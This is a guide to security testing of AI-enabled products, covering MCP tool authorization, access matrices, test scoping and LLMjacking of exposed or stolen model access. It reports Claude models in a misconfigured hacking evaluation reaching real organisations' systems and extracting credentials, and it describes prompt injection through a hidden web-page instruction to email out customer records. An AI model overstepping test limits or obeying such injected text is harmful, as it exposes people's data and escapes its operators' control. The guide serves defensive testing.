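# Security testing of AI-enabled products: model access, tool connections and permissions

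## What an AI-enabled product is made of and where access can fail

Security testing of an AI-enabled product checks who can reach the product and what it will do for each of them. An AI-enabled product is software in which a model answers requests or takes actions, together with everything connected to it. The model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a database or send an email by itself. A second program, the host, runs the conversation. When the model outputs a request for an action, the host passes it to a tool, which is a function such as looking up an order or sending an email. The tools connect to ordinary business systems, such as order databases, mail servers and payment services. Most links in this chain need a credential, meaning a password, key or token that proves who is making the request, and access can fail at any link.

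### The shop assistant

A hypothetical online shop has a customer-service assistant on its website. The assistant has six tools, which let it look up an order, issue a refund, search customer records, send email, fetch a web page and run a database query. Its four callers are someone not logged in, customer A, customer B and a support worker.

The shop lets anyone ask about delivery times and the returns policy without logging in. Each customer may also see their own orders, but not anyone else's. Only the support worker may search customer records or issue refunds. The example includes two customers with the same level of access because a check that only separates customers from staff would let A read B's orders, and a tester with a single customer account would not notice.

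Enforcing those rules takes two checks. Authentication establishes who is making a request, as when the shop checks A's password. Authorization determines whether that caller may perform the requested action, and developers can forget it even when they get authentication right. With authorization in place, the order system blocks A from seeing an order that belongs to B, even though A is properly logged in.

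### How a host finds and calls tools

Many products connect models to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets hosts discover and call tools offered by separate programs, called MCP servers. The protocol's main developer kits get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the project's announcement of its July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

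Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that the host creates one client, a small connecting component, for each server. The host keeps the full conversation, enforces security policy and handles users' authorization decisions. Each server gets only the context it needs. For example, a server that looks up orders receives an order number but normally none of the customer's chat, so it cannot use the conversation to check whether the request was fair.

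Servers can be local or remote. A local server is a program that the client starts on its own machine and communicates with through the program's standard input and output. A remote server listens at a web address. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* explains that local servers typically serve one client and remote servers typically serve many. A mistake about who is calling therefore usually matters more on a remote server.

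The two forms also get their credentials differently. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a local server takes them from its environment, such as a settings file on the machine. A remote server that supports authorization should use OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorize one program to act on their account with another without sharing a password. But authorization is optional in MCP. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) says only that servers "should" authenticate all connections, yet Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) says every server "must" implement proper access controls. Each developer decides what counts as proper. A server with no login can still exchange messages with any host without an error, so working MCP traffic is not evidence of access control.

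To find out which tools exist, a host sends each server a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with every tool's name, a plain-language description and the inputs it accepts. The host merges the lists from all its servers and passes them to the model. The model reads the user's message alongside the descriptions, picks a tool and fills in the inputs. The host then sends a `tools/call` request to the server that provides the tool.

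A server may vary its tool list with the caller's permissions, so the support worker's list can include the refund tool while customer A's omits it. Omitting the tool doesn't block calls to it, because a caller who guesses its name can still send a `tools/call`. Only a check at the time of the call will stop the refund. Sending such a call takes little skill. Since the July 2026 version, each request stands alone, with no opening handshake or session, so a tester or an attacker can write one by hand and post it directly to a remote server without involving a model.

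### One request, step by step

Suppose customer A logs in and asks where order 1042 is. The order-lookup tool runs on a remote MCP server, and that server has one database account for the whole shop.

| Step | What happens | Whose credential | Who allows or refuses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. User to host | A's browser sends the question to the shop's website | A's login session | The host, which checks that A has logged in |
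| 2. Host to model | The host sends the conversation and the tool list to the model endpoint, the network address that accepts requests for a model to process | The shop's key | The operator of the endpoint, which checks the shop's key and has no account for A |
| 3. Model to host | The model's output names the order-lookup tool and the number 1042 | None | The host, if its developers wrote a rule or a confirmation prompt |
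| 4. Host to MCP server | The host sends the `tools/call` request | A token for A, one token for the whole shop, or nothing | The MCP server, if its developers wrote a check |
| 5. MCP server to backend | The server queries the order database | The server's own database account | The database, which checks that account's permissions |
| 6. The way back | The order details pass through the server and the host to the model, which writes the reply | None | The host, which can filter the details before the model gets them |

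A's identity is established at step 1 but lost by step 5. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the normal arrangement, in which backend systems receive the MCP server's identity but no information about who or what prompted the call. If A requests order 1042 and it belongs to B, the database will still return it, because the account making the request is allowed to read every order. Some component must check whether A owns the order before step 5, and the server can do so at step 4 only if the host has sent it something that identifies A.

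An MCP server can identify who started a request if each user logs in through OAuth, because it can read the user's identity from the verified token. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends tying users' stored data to that identity. A server that takes no token, or the same token for everyone, cannot identify the user. *Why MCP security is different* extends this limitation to MCP servers in general because MCP does not inherently carry the user's identity from host to server, but that claim is too strong for servers where each user logs in through OAuth.

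Huang and colleagues saw three patterns in how developers handle authorization in MCP servers. Some servers perform no authorization. Many authorize once, keep the resulting credential and use it for every later call, whoever makes it. A smaller number tie the authorization to the caller and ask again when a new caller appears. The researchers call the underlying fault caller identity confusion, meaning that a tool server fails to tie an authorization to the caller who obtained it. Of the 6,137 servers they measured, 2,846 (46.4%) had missing, cached or reused authorization. They counted server programs rather than finished products, and a cached login is a smaller problem on a laptop with one user than on a server that answers all of a shop's customers. Still, a tester has no grounds for assuming that an unfamiliar MCP server checks its callers.

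### Tokens, scopes and least privilege

An access token is a credential that OAuth produces. A customer approves the assistant once, and the client then sends the token with each request instead of a password. A token's scope is the set of operations it permits, so a token with a scope named `orders:read` lets its holder look up an order but not refund one. Least privilege is the rule that a component gets only the permissions its task needs. Under this rule, the order-lookup server's database account would be able to read the orders table but change nothing.

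A remote server that follows the MCP rules returns HTTP status code 401 when a request carries no valid token, and 403 when the token is valid but doesn't carry enough permission. Testers need to tell the two apart. If a tester calls the refund tool with customer A's token, the server should return 403. A 401 shows only that the token was invalid, perhaps because it had expired, so the tester still doesn't know whether customers can issue refunds.

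Scopes usually describe kinds of operation, not which records a user may access. A and B both hold `orders:read`, but that scope doesn't identify who owns order 1042. The security guide for Model Context Protocol lists treating the scopes in a token as sufficient, with no authorization logic on the server, as a common mistake.

### The confused deputy and prompt injection

A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that is open to misuse by someone who lacks it. The order-lookup server is one if it fetches B's order for A with its all-orders account. (The MCP security guide uses the term for a narrower fault in OAuth logins, where an attacker's client benefits from consent that the user gave to a different one.)

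Prompt injection is text that a model reads as data but follows as an instruction. For example, the support worker asks the assistant to summarise a manufacturer's web page that contains a hidden instruction to search the customer records and email them to an outside address.

When the two are combined, the attacker needs no account at the shop. The attacker writes the web page, the support worker's login supplies the authority, and the host sends two well-formed calls with valid credentials. The calls pass every authentication check. They also pass every authorization check based only on the caller, because the support worker is allowed to search customer records and send email. Stopping this attack requires examining how much the assistant is allowed to do.

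### Excessive agency

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, uses the term "excessive agency" for an AI application that has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that excessive agency ranks third in OWASP's 2026 list for applications built on language models, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines the risk to cover damage from any cause, including text injected by an attacker and a model's poor performance on an innocent request.

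The first cause is too many functions. OWASP's example is a developer who wants an assistant to read documents and picks an extension that can also modify and delete them. Another example is a plugin that developers tried, replaced and never removed. In the shop assistant, the most likely example is the database tool, which accepts any query when the job probably needs only three or four fixed ones.

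Overly broad permissions are a separate problem, because even a tool with a single narrow function can log in with a powerful account. OWASP describes a tool that only reads data but connects to its database with an account that can also update, insert and delete. Another of its examples is a tool meant to access one person's documents that connects with an account covering everyone's. The shop's order lookup has this second problem.

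The last cause, too much autonomy, means that the product takes high-impact actions without independent approval. For example, a refund tool might pay out as soon as the model calls it. MCP's guidance is that a human should always be able to deny a tool call, but the protection depends on which human is asked. Asking the user to confirm protects them from the model's mistakes, but it doesn't protect the shop from a user who is misusing the product. If customer A is trying to read customer B's order, A can simply confirm the lookup.

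In one of OWASP's scenarios, an assistant summarises a person's incoming mail using a plugin that can also send mail. An attacker sends a message instructing the model to search the inbox and forward what it finds. A plugin that can only read mail, a read-only OAuth scope, or a rule that the user must press "send" would each prevent this. Each remedy addresses a different cause and works without the others, so a tester should check each one separately. Limiting how fast the plugin can send would only reduce the damage.

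OWASP also advises developers to put authorization in the downstream systems rather than rely on the model to decide what is allowed. Those systems should check every request against policy. An instruction to the model never to reveal one customer's orders to another may work most of the time, but a cleverly worded message can override it, whereas a database permission does not depend on wording. However, the order system cannot apply a rule about A if requests identify only the server's shared account. OWASP therefore also recommends running each action in the context of the specific user, with the minimum privileges needed. With both measures in place, the order system refuses A's request for B's order whatever the model wrote.

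### Why chat tests and web tests each miss faults

Testing a product through its chat window can mislead. Suppose a tester logs in as user A and asks for user B's order, and the assistant declines. The MCP server may have refused the call. The model may have declined without calling the tool, in which case the test never reached the server's check. Or the server may have returned B's order and the model left it out of its reply, in which case the server has already released data it should have withheld, and a differently worded question may reveal it. These cases look identical in the chat window, so the tester needs a record of the tool calls and their results to tell them apart. A chat test also misses anyone who bypasses the chat. Huang and colleagues point out that a remote agent can call any MCP server whose address it can reach.

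Ordinary web application testing covers some of that gap. OWASP recommends both static testing, which examines code and configuration without running them, and dynamic testing, which observes how the running system responds. Much of the skill carries over. Tabata (2026) argues in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that MCP authorization is mostly established OAuth practice applied to longer chains of hosts, servers and downstream systems. That seems right for logins and tokens, but the argument is less reassuring about what happens after login, where Huang and colleagues found servers reusing one caller's authorization for the next.

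Web testing tools can also miss access failures in these products. A remote MCP server has a single address for all its tools, so a scanner that works address by address may record one page that requires a login and never try the refund tool with a customer's token. A local server that communicates over standard input and output has no web address to scan. In the attack on the support worker, each request is valid on its own. The fault is that a stranger's web page caused the requests, and a tester can see this only by running the model, the tools and the hostile page together.

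## Setting the scope and listing what must be tested

Testing the model, the tools and a hostile page together can send real emails and pay real refunds. Before sending the first request, the tester therefore gets written permission, lists the components, draws the trust boundaries, writes down what each caller may do, chooses the tests and defines what counts as a pass. OWASP's *AI security testing* follows much the same order, starting with scope and introducing attack scenarios only once the tester understands the system. The tester often has to get more permission after listing the components, because the list includes a service whose owner has not agreed to the testing.

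### Written permission

The permission document should name the systems in scope, the dates, the person who approved the test and someone who can stop it. Without this document, calling the refund tool with a stranger's order number may be a crime, regardless of the tester's intent.

Employees and contractors get permission to test from the product's owner. Outside researchers usually rely on a published policy, which may include a safe harbor. This is a statement that the organisation treats good-faith research as authorized and will not take legal action over it. These protections came late to AI. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI) describes an earlier study of seven leading AI developers, which found that none offered outside researchers comprehensive protection. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which hosts programmes for reporting security flaws, announced a standard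 safe harbor for AI research. Its chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the text builds on earlier protections for security researchers, including a change in US Justice Department policy.

HackerOne keeps a separate safe harbor for traditional security research. A tester of the shop assistant needs both kinds of protection, because some tests attack an ordinary web server and others try to manipulate a model. A policy may cover only one kind of testing. For example, the bug bounty rules that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in May 2026 cover flaws in infrastructure and code but exclude jailbreaks and other problems with the model's responses. The shop's document should therefore state explicitly whether the tester may steer the model into calling tools.

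Many of Anthropic's other rules would suit the shop. Researchers must register with a dedicated email address and add a header with their handle to their requests, so that Anthropic can identify test traffic. They may exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it exists. They may not keep any data, and they must report any they reach by accident. They may attack only their own accounts. Under that last rule, the shop would have to give the tester both customer accounts, since requesting B's order as A is an attack on B.

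An owner can authorize testing only of systems it controls. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excludes systems that third parties own or run, including those of Anthropic's service providers, and refers researchers to those companies' own rules. The shop likewise cannot authorize tests of its model provider, mail service or payment company. The tester needs each provider's written agreement or a test environment that the provider offers. If neither is available, the tester can substitute a dummy service.

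### The dispute between Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026 Cathedral, a new security startup founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through other companies' sales, HR and IT software. According to Cathedral's draft report, the material the agents reached included salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages.

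Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had accessed a "limited set" of those systems. According to the company's account in Yildirim (2026), *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, they got business contacts and some basic user account records, but no Claude conversations, source code or model weights. They had first spent several days trying and failing to breach Anthropic's own software. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day.

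Both sides agree that the agents gained access but disagree about Cathedral's conduct. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by failing to disclose the full extent of its testing, and of overstating the danger to national security. Cathedral replies that it kept data access to the absolute minimum, in line with good research practice. Both could be right, since limiting the data its agents accessed doesn't mean Cathedral reported all of its testing. Submitting a complete log of the agents' requests with the findings would settle most of the dispute.

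It is harder to decide whether the test was within scope. Chowdhary places it under Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure programme, while Yildirim describes a programme that pays rewards. Anthropic had closed its older disclosure programme in May and sent researchers to the bug bounty, so the bounty rules probably applied. Those rules allow a discretionary $100 for flaws that third parties fix, which suggests that Anthropic expected some reports about other companies' software. Yet the 2025 policy excludes suppliers' systems. A company's account in a supplier's software is not clearly in or out of scope, because the supplier runs the software and the customer controls the account and its data.

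An outside researcher carries most of the risk when the scope is ambiguous. Anthropic's safe harbor applies only if the company decides, in its "sole determination", that the researcher acted in good faith. A contract that names each connected service and states what the tester may do there is much safer for both sides.

### The inventory

The inventory lists everything that can receive a request, hold a credential or store data.

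| Component | What to record | Example from the shop assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model endpoints | Address, operator, who holds a key | The provider's endpoint, which the host calls with the shop's key |
| Gateways (programs that forward requests to models or tools) | What they check, which credentials they add | A gateway that adds the shop's key to every request |
| Tools and their definitions | Name, description, inputs, whether the tool reads or changes data | The six tools, with a dated copy of each definition |
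| MCP servers | Local or remote, version, who maintains them | The remote order-lookup server |
| Service accounts (accounts that programs use) | Permissions in each backend system | The database account that can read every order |
| Tokens | Owner, scopes, expiry date, where the product stores them | Customer A's token with the scope `orders:read` |
| Data stores | Contents, including logs, caches and search indexes | Orders, customer records, saved chats |
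| Test and debug interfaces | Address, login, whether the live system has them | A developer's page that calls tools without the chat |

People tend to leave out the last row, although a debug page can give an attacker access to everything else on the list. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how a Claude model broke into a real company's application during a misconfigured test, partly by reading credentials from an exposed debug page. Endpoints that suppliers host belong in the inventory too. A commentator in SiliconANGLE (2026) blamed "a contractor, a URL pattern and a Day-One guess" for unauthorized access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model.

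The tester starts with the developers' own list and checks it against four other records. One is the source code, which the tester searches for model and MCP libraries, web addresses and the names of settings that hold keys. This search finds connections the product has not used yet, but it misses anything added by hand after release.

Configuration files on the running machines fill part of that gap. They list a local MCP server as a command for the host to run, and that line may be the only sign of the server. Some connections appear without the user's knowledge. Antiy CERT's *Risk Analysis of Unauthorized Pre-Configuration of High-Privilege Browser Communication Channels* follows up an April 2026 disclosure by the privacy researcher Alexander Hanff, who complained that Anthropic's desktop app for Mac had set up a privileged channel to the browser without authorization.

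Network logs show where the host and the servers connect. The tester compares several weeks of destinations with the inventory and asks about any that are missing from the inventory. A job that runs once a quarter may not appear in the logs, and a shared gateway can hide many destinations behind one address. In the cloud accounts, the tester lists model endpoints, service accounts and keys with the date of last use. The tester also checks the bills for undeclared models, though searching the cloud accounts won't find a server on a developer's laptop.

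As a last check, the tester sends each MCP server a `tools/list` request using each caller's token in turn and compares the replies with the documentation. Researchers also scan the internet for exposed MCP servers, and an owner can search their results for its own addresses.

### Trust boundaries

A trust boundary is a point where requests or data pass between parts of the system that different people control or that have different permissions. The shop assistant has trust boundaries between the browser and the host, the host and the model provider, the host and each MCP server, and each MCP server and its backend. Text also enters the system across these boundaries, and OWASP advises testers to list every outside input, including retrieved documents, tool outputs and messages from other agents.

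For each boundary, the tester notes whose identity crosses it and which component checks that identity. In the order lookup, for example, A's identity never reaches the database. The tester puts a boundary at the top of the test list if no identity crosses it or no component checks the identity. The web-page tool brings in a stranger's text with no identity attached, so tests with hostile content start there.

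### The access matrix

An access matrix is a table of callers against tools that shows what each caller should be allowed to do. The shop assistant has four callers and six tools, so its matrix has 24 cells.

| Tool | Not logged in | Customer A | Customer B | Support worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Deny | Own records only | Own records only | Allow |
| Issue a refund | Deny | Deny | Deny | Allow |
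| Search customer records | Deny | Deny | Deny | Allow |
| Send email | Deny | Own address only | Own address only | Allow |
| Fetch a web page | Shop's help pages only | Shop's help pages only | Shop's help pages only | Public pages only |
| Run a database query | Deny | Deny | Deny | Approved queries only |

The tester fills in the cells from the shop's rules, because copying what the product does today would turn every existing fault into a rule. The shop has already decided who may see orders, search records and issue refunds, but someone there must still decide the lower three rows, including whether a customer may have the assistant email a friend. Software cannot make these decisions, and AppSec Labs, a security testing firm, classes the authorization of tool calls as manual work because a scanner cannot determine which user should have access to which function.

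A cell marked "own records only" needs at least two tests. Suppose order 1041 belongs to A and order 1042 to B. The tester logs in as A and requests order 1041, which the server should return, and then order 1042, which it should refuse. Both tests are needed to show that the server distinguishes between the two owners, because the first would also pass if the server returned every order to everyone, and the second would also pass if the server were down or the token had expired.

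The same reasoning applies to every cell with a condition. The matrix has 9 of those, 11 plain denials and 4 plain permissions, so it needs at least 33 tests (two for each conditional cell and one for each of the others). A plain denial also needs a comparison. If the server refuses A's refund, the tester repeats the call as the support worker to check that the tool was working.

A product can pass all 33 tests and still be vulnerable to prompt injection, because each test in the matrix checks a single call and the attack on the support worker combines two permitted calls.

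### How much the tester should know

Testers can start with no inside knowledge, with accounts and documentation, or with full access to the source code. The choice affects which faults they can find.

| Starting point | Faults it can reveal | Faults it tends to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inside knowledge | Open endpoints, servers with no login, exposed debug pages, forgotten suppliers | Almost everything behind a login | Days of searching, with no certain result |
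| Accounts and documentation | Customers who can read each other's records or call staff tools | Unused credentials, spare permissions that no test happened to use | The owner's time to set up accounts, dummy data and logs |
| Source code and configuration | Missing checks in rarely used code, keys in files, rules that exist only in the model's instructions | Differences between the code and the running system | Skilled reading time, and the tester sees the owner's secrets |

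Cathedral's result shows why an outsider's view is useful, because a matrix for the Claude product would have had no row for Anthropic's HR software. But an outsider cannot fill in most of the shop's matrix. For example, AppSec Labs' authorization test requires a list of the functions, two accounts with different privileges and a view of the model's calls.

For the shop, the sensible minimum is to give the tester accounts and documentation, plus the source code for any server whose credential covers all customers. If the budget also allows a test from an outsider's position, it should come before the tester reads the documents.

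### Choosing the tests and defining a pass

OWASP recommends first confirming that each control works in normal use, because otherwise a tester can't tell a control that broke under attack from one that never worked. Next, the tester sends the calls in the matrix straight to the MCP servers, without the model, and then repeats them through the chat. OWASP also recommends setting the minimum coverage in advance and reporting anything left untested as a finding.

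The criterion for passing a test depends on which component makes the decision. A server's ownership check should return the same result every time, so the test fails if the server returns another user's order even once, whether or not the model includes that order in its reply. OWASP applies the same rule to document search.

A model's behaviour varies from run to run, so the tester repeats each test that depends on it and reports how often the attack succeeds. If an attack fails in all of 50 independent runs, its true success rate could still be as high as about 6% (the 95% upper confidence limit). The tester and the owner should agree on the number of runs and the acceptable rate before they see any results. OWASP warns against dismissing a severe outcome only because it was rare.

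OWASP asks for the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as in production. AppSec Labs asks for a non-production environment, because a successful test causes real actions. A copy of the live system with invented data can satisfy both. Copies drift from the live system, and a service account in the copy may have fewer permissions than the live one, so the tester compares the two configurations and reports the differences.

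### Running the tests safely

Each caller in the matrix gets its own test account, which the tester uses for nothing else. The tester plants dummy records with a unique phrase in each. If the phrase from B's order turns up in A's session, a text search will find it, and no real customer's data is exposed. The tools' actions should be harmless even when an attack works. The refund tool connects to the payment company's test mode, and the email tool can reach only mailboxes the tester owns.

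Testing needs a spending limit, because an agent that keeps calling itself runs up a bill with the model provider. AppSec Labs asks for explicit permission before testing for this kind of loop or pointing a web-page tool at internal systems.

Limits on a test work better when the network enforces them than when a prompt states them, as Anthropic's July 2026 report shows. Claude models took part in hacking exercises against fictional companies. The prompt said they had no internet access, but it set no limits on where they could look for the target. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment, had left the machines online, and models entered the systems of three real organisations. In four runs the fictional company shared its name with a real web domain, and the model extracted credentials and reached several hundred rows of live data. The earliest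 incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the company disclosed a fourth case in September.

Anthropic concluded that checking every route to the internet beforehand, and watching the logs live, would have helped expose the problem sooner. Testers of smaller products can do the same. They can block all traffic except to addresses in the inventory, and give invented companies domain names under `example.com`, which nobody can register.

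The permission document should also list the conditions that stop the test. For the shop assistant, these would include a real customer's data in any response, a request to an address outside the inventory, spending above the limit, and errors in the live shop. If any of these occurs, the tester revokes the test tokens, saves the logs and calls the named contact. At the end of the work, the tester removes every test account and token, because a forgotten account with a support worker's permissions is an access fault.

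## Testing who can reach and use the model

The tester starts with the model endpoints, because every request to a model costs somebody money, even when no tools are attached. Security researchers use the term "LLMjacking" for using someone else's paid or self-hosted model without permission. Sysdig, a cloud security company, dates the first documented attacks to mid-2024.

The shop's inventory includes a gateway that adds the shop's key to each request. Suppose a developer also runs a small open model on a rented server to try out new prompts. An outsider could use one of these models by five routes.

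| Route | Example at the shop | First test | Passing result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint without a login | The developer's rented server answers anyone | Send a request with no credential from outside the shop's network | No connection, or a refusal |
| Leaked or stolen key | The provider key is in the website's code | Search code, apps and logs | No working key turns up |
| Over-broad cloud role | An account for storing product photos can also run models | Call a model under that role | A refusal |
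| Gateway that accepts any model name | The gateway forwards a request for the provider's most expensive model | Name a model the shop doesn't use | The gateway refuses without contacting the provider |
| Product that works as an open relay | The chat window writes a stranger's software | Send off-topic work in bulk as one visitor | A limit on length or number takes effect |

Closing one route to the model leaves the others open. A strict login on the gateway, for example, doesn't stop someone with a copied key from calling the provider directly.

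### Requests with the wrong credential

The tester sends every endpoint the same set of requests, each with a short prompt and a low limit on answer length to keep costs down. The valid request goes first, so the tester can compare the refusals with its response.

| What the tester sends | Expected result | Likely fault if the model answers |
|---|---|---|
| A valid credential | An answer | None |
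| No credential | 401 | The endpoint has no login |
| A made-up credential | 401 | The endpoint checks only that a credential is present |
| An expired or revoked credential | 401 | The endpoint checks the form of the credential, or remembers an old approval |
| Customer A's login with the number of B's saved chat | 403 or 404 | The host checks the login but not who owns the chat |
| A valid credential with a model or management function outside its permissions | 403 | The credential is too broad |

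Status codes vary between products, so the tester also checks the usage record. A request still costs money if the endpoint runs the model before returning an error.

Testers need to send separate requests to management functions, which include listing, loading and deleting models, creating keys, reading logs and changing budgets. A server may protect text generation and leave these functions open, or the reverse.

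### Endpoints without a login

Ollama is a free program for running models on one's own hardware. By default it accepts connections only from the same machine, but one setting opens it to the internet. *Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS with the internet-scanning company Censys, reports how many servers were reachable this way. Over 293 days, scans found 175,108 servers in 130 countries, with 7.23 million observations in total.

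Far fewer servers were open on any one day. In the scans, 36% of the servers appeared only once, while about 23,000 persistent servers accounted for most of the observations. A tester who scans the shop's addresses once could therefore miss a developer's server that runs only on weekday afternoons. Repeating the scan at different hours for a few weeks helps, as does checking the setting on the machine.

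More than 48% of the servers advertised tool calling. Ollama advertises it when a model can write tool requests in the right format, even if nothing is connected to the server. The program that sends each request supplies the tool definitions and runs the tools, just as the shop's host does. The 48% therefore probably depends more on which models are popular than on what strangers can reach through them. SentinelLABS rates tool calling without a login as the most severe risk it found, but it reads too much into the figure when it concludes that these servers can run code and reach other systems.

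The tester finds out which programs use the server and what they can do. Some may expose company documents. SentinelLABS saw combinations of models on some servers that suggest document search, but it did not confirm what the servers held.

An attacker can use a model that has no tools attached by supplying their own. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes a request that the security company Symantec captured with a honeypot, a decoy server that records whatever reaches it. The request carried about 74 tool definitions, including tools for scanning the internet and copying exposed databases. It also included an instruction to work for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human for approval. Presumably, the attackers' own program would have run the tools and the model's owner would have paid for the planning. Symantec lists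 the targets as including open model servers, gateways, hastily built test systems and MCP servers, which need their own login tests.

Attackers find exposed model servers quickly. In late October 2026, Vectoral, a fraud-detection company, put 14 decoys online that looked like misconfigured model servers and gateways. Lenhard (2026), in *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*, reports that the first malicious request came within five hours. Over four weeks, the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. Only about 6% of the addresses sent requests for a model to generate anything, and roughly three quarters of all requests were for information such as model lists and version numbers. An owner who looks only for unexpected model output would miss most of this early activity.

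Figures from decoys are a poor guide to trends because each project counts differently. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports an average of 972 attacks a day on decoys around the start of 2026, but those were sessions, each of which can contain many requests. Traffic to a decoy does show that leaving a server open for even an afternoon is a real risk, but not how many real products attackers have used.

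### The 2026 Ollama memory leak

An open model server can also leak its users' data. MITRE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, describes a fault in Ollama versions before 0.17.1. A malformed model file makes the server read beyond the memory set aside for it, and the attacker can then send the result to their own server. The leaked memory may hold API keys, the product's instructions and other users' conversations. In the standard version of Ollama, the two functions involved don't require a login. The entry lists a severity score of 9.1 out of 10.

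Cyera, which found the flaw, estimates in its report *Bleeding Llama* that the flaw could affect 300,000 servers. That is well above the SentinelLABS count, and neither figure shows how many servers attackers exploited.

The safe test is to query the running server for its version, because trying the attack could crash the server or expose real conversations. Checking the version on disk isn't enough, since the server may not have been restarted since an upgrade. Scanners can also be late to detect a flaw. MITRE dates public disclosure of this one to 25 February 2026, but the catalogue entry appeared only on 4 May, so a scanner relying on the catalogue would have missed it for almost ten weeks.

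For owners who cannot upgrade at once, the entry suggests keeping the server on a trusted network, requiring a login for the two functions, and restricting outbound traffic. The tester checks whichever of these measures the owner chose. Requiring a login for only those two functions would stop the leak but still let strangers run the model. If an old version was ever reachable from the internet, the owner should also replace every key the server held.

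### Leaked and stolen keys

A provider's key usually works for anyone who holds it. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) describes a market in stolen keys. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) says the findings come from incidents that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled across several cloud and model providers. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Google as seeing charges above $100,000 in a single day, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations before they cut off access.

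Some groups break in, and others resell the access. One reseller, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited use of the most advanced models, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google infers from the price that the service can profit only by using stolen keys. Markovic (2026) reports in *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* that someone supplying keys to Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, costing the victim nearly $1 million.

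These cases were serious enough for a company to call in incident responders, so they show how bad a theft can get but not how often one happens. They also show which routes of access to test. Intruders most often started with a stolen cloud credential, such as a service account key or an active session token. Others collected model keys from public code on GitHub.

The tester first searches for keys in the source code, including old versions, because a key deleted from a file remains in the history. Next, the tester opens the shop's website and watches where the browser sends requests. If any go straight to the model provider, the browser must hold a credential, which means every visitor has one. Some providers issue short-lived tokens for this purpose, so the tester checks what the credential permits and when it expires. The tester then unpacks any mobile apps and searches them for keys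 too, and finally searches logs, error reports and saved chats.

Searching for exposed keys by pattern can miss a gateway's own key format. The tester therefore gives the test copy a new key, runs ordinary requests and some designed to cause errors, and searches everything the product wrote for that exact string. This search can still miss the key if a log encodes or shortens it. Automated release checks can repeat the search on each new version.

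If an unfamiliar key turns up, the owner compares it with the provider's list of active keys. The tester shouldn't try the key, because it may belong to another company.

A search won't find a copy of a key on a thief's computer, so the tester also checks whether the owner would notice someone using it. The group that took keys from GitHub checked that they worked by sending requests too small to trigger the victim's alerts. The tester does the same with a test key, from an IP address the product has never used. These requests should trigger an alert for new addresses, but they almost certainly won't trigger a spending alert.

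### Over-broad cloud roles

In a cloud account, a program can often run a model without a model key by acting under any role (a named set of permissions) that allows it to run models. Red Sky Alliance describes a case seen by the security company Fortinet, in which a leaked long-lived key for Amazon Web Services (AWS) led to unauthorized use of paid models on Bedrock, Amazon's model service. *AWSの漏洩したアクセスキーを悪用しAmazon Bedrockを不正利用 AIモデル料金を被害者負担にする「LLMjacking」* (三村, 2026) reports that the key had AdministratorAccess, a permission set that allows almost everything and doesn't need to mention models by name. A tester who searches only for roles with "Bedrock" in their permissions would miss this access.

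The tester works out which roles can run a model in practice, then tries each one in a test account. The shop assistant's role should be able to call its own model, but not a different model or any model in another region. It also should not be able to create a key, switch on a new service or raise a budget. McCloskey (2026), in *Beyond valid credentials*, found scripts that try stolen AWS credentials on Bedrock in several regions, so a restriction that covers only the shop's home region leaves the other regions open.

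Monitoring can have a similar gap if it covers only one way of calling the model. Bedrock accepts model requests through two calls, `InvokeModel` and `Converse`, and McCloskey found attackers' tools that used one or the other to check credentials. The tester sends a request through each call and confirms that both appear in the logs and trigger the same alert.

Sometimes an attacker can get cloud credentials without stealing them. 西村's *Cognitoの自己サインアップが有効だと、誰でもAWSの一時認証情報を取得できる* describes a case that the monitoring company Datadog reported in November 2026. An attacking AI agent signed up as a new user of an application, exchanged its login for temporary AWS credentials and began exploring the account. The attack relied on a combination of settings rather than a software flaw. Any shop that lets customers register themselves should test for this. The tester creates an ordinary customer account,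 collects any cloud credentials that come with the login, and tries to run a model with them.

### Gateways that accept any model name

A request to a model normally includes the model's name. If the shop's gateway passes the name along unchecked, anyone who can reach the gateway can choose the most expensive model the shop's key allows. The tester sends requests with the approved name, the name of a more expensive model and an invented name, and checks where each refusal comes from. If the provider returns an error because the invented model does not exist, the gateway has failed the test, since it forwarded the request and a request for the expensive model would probably have worked.

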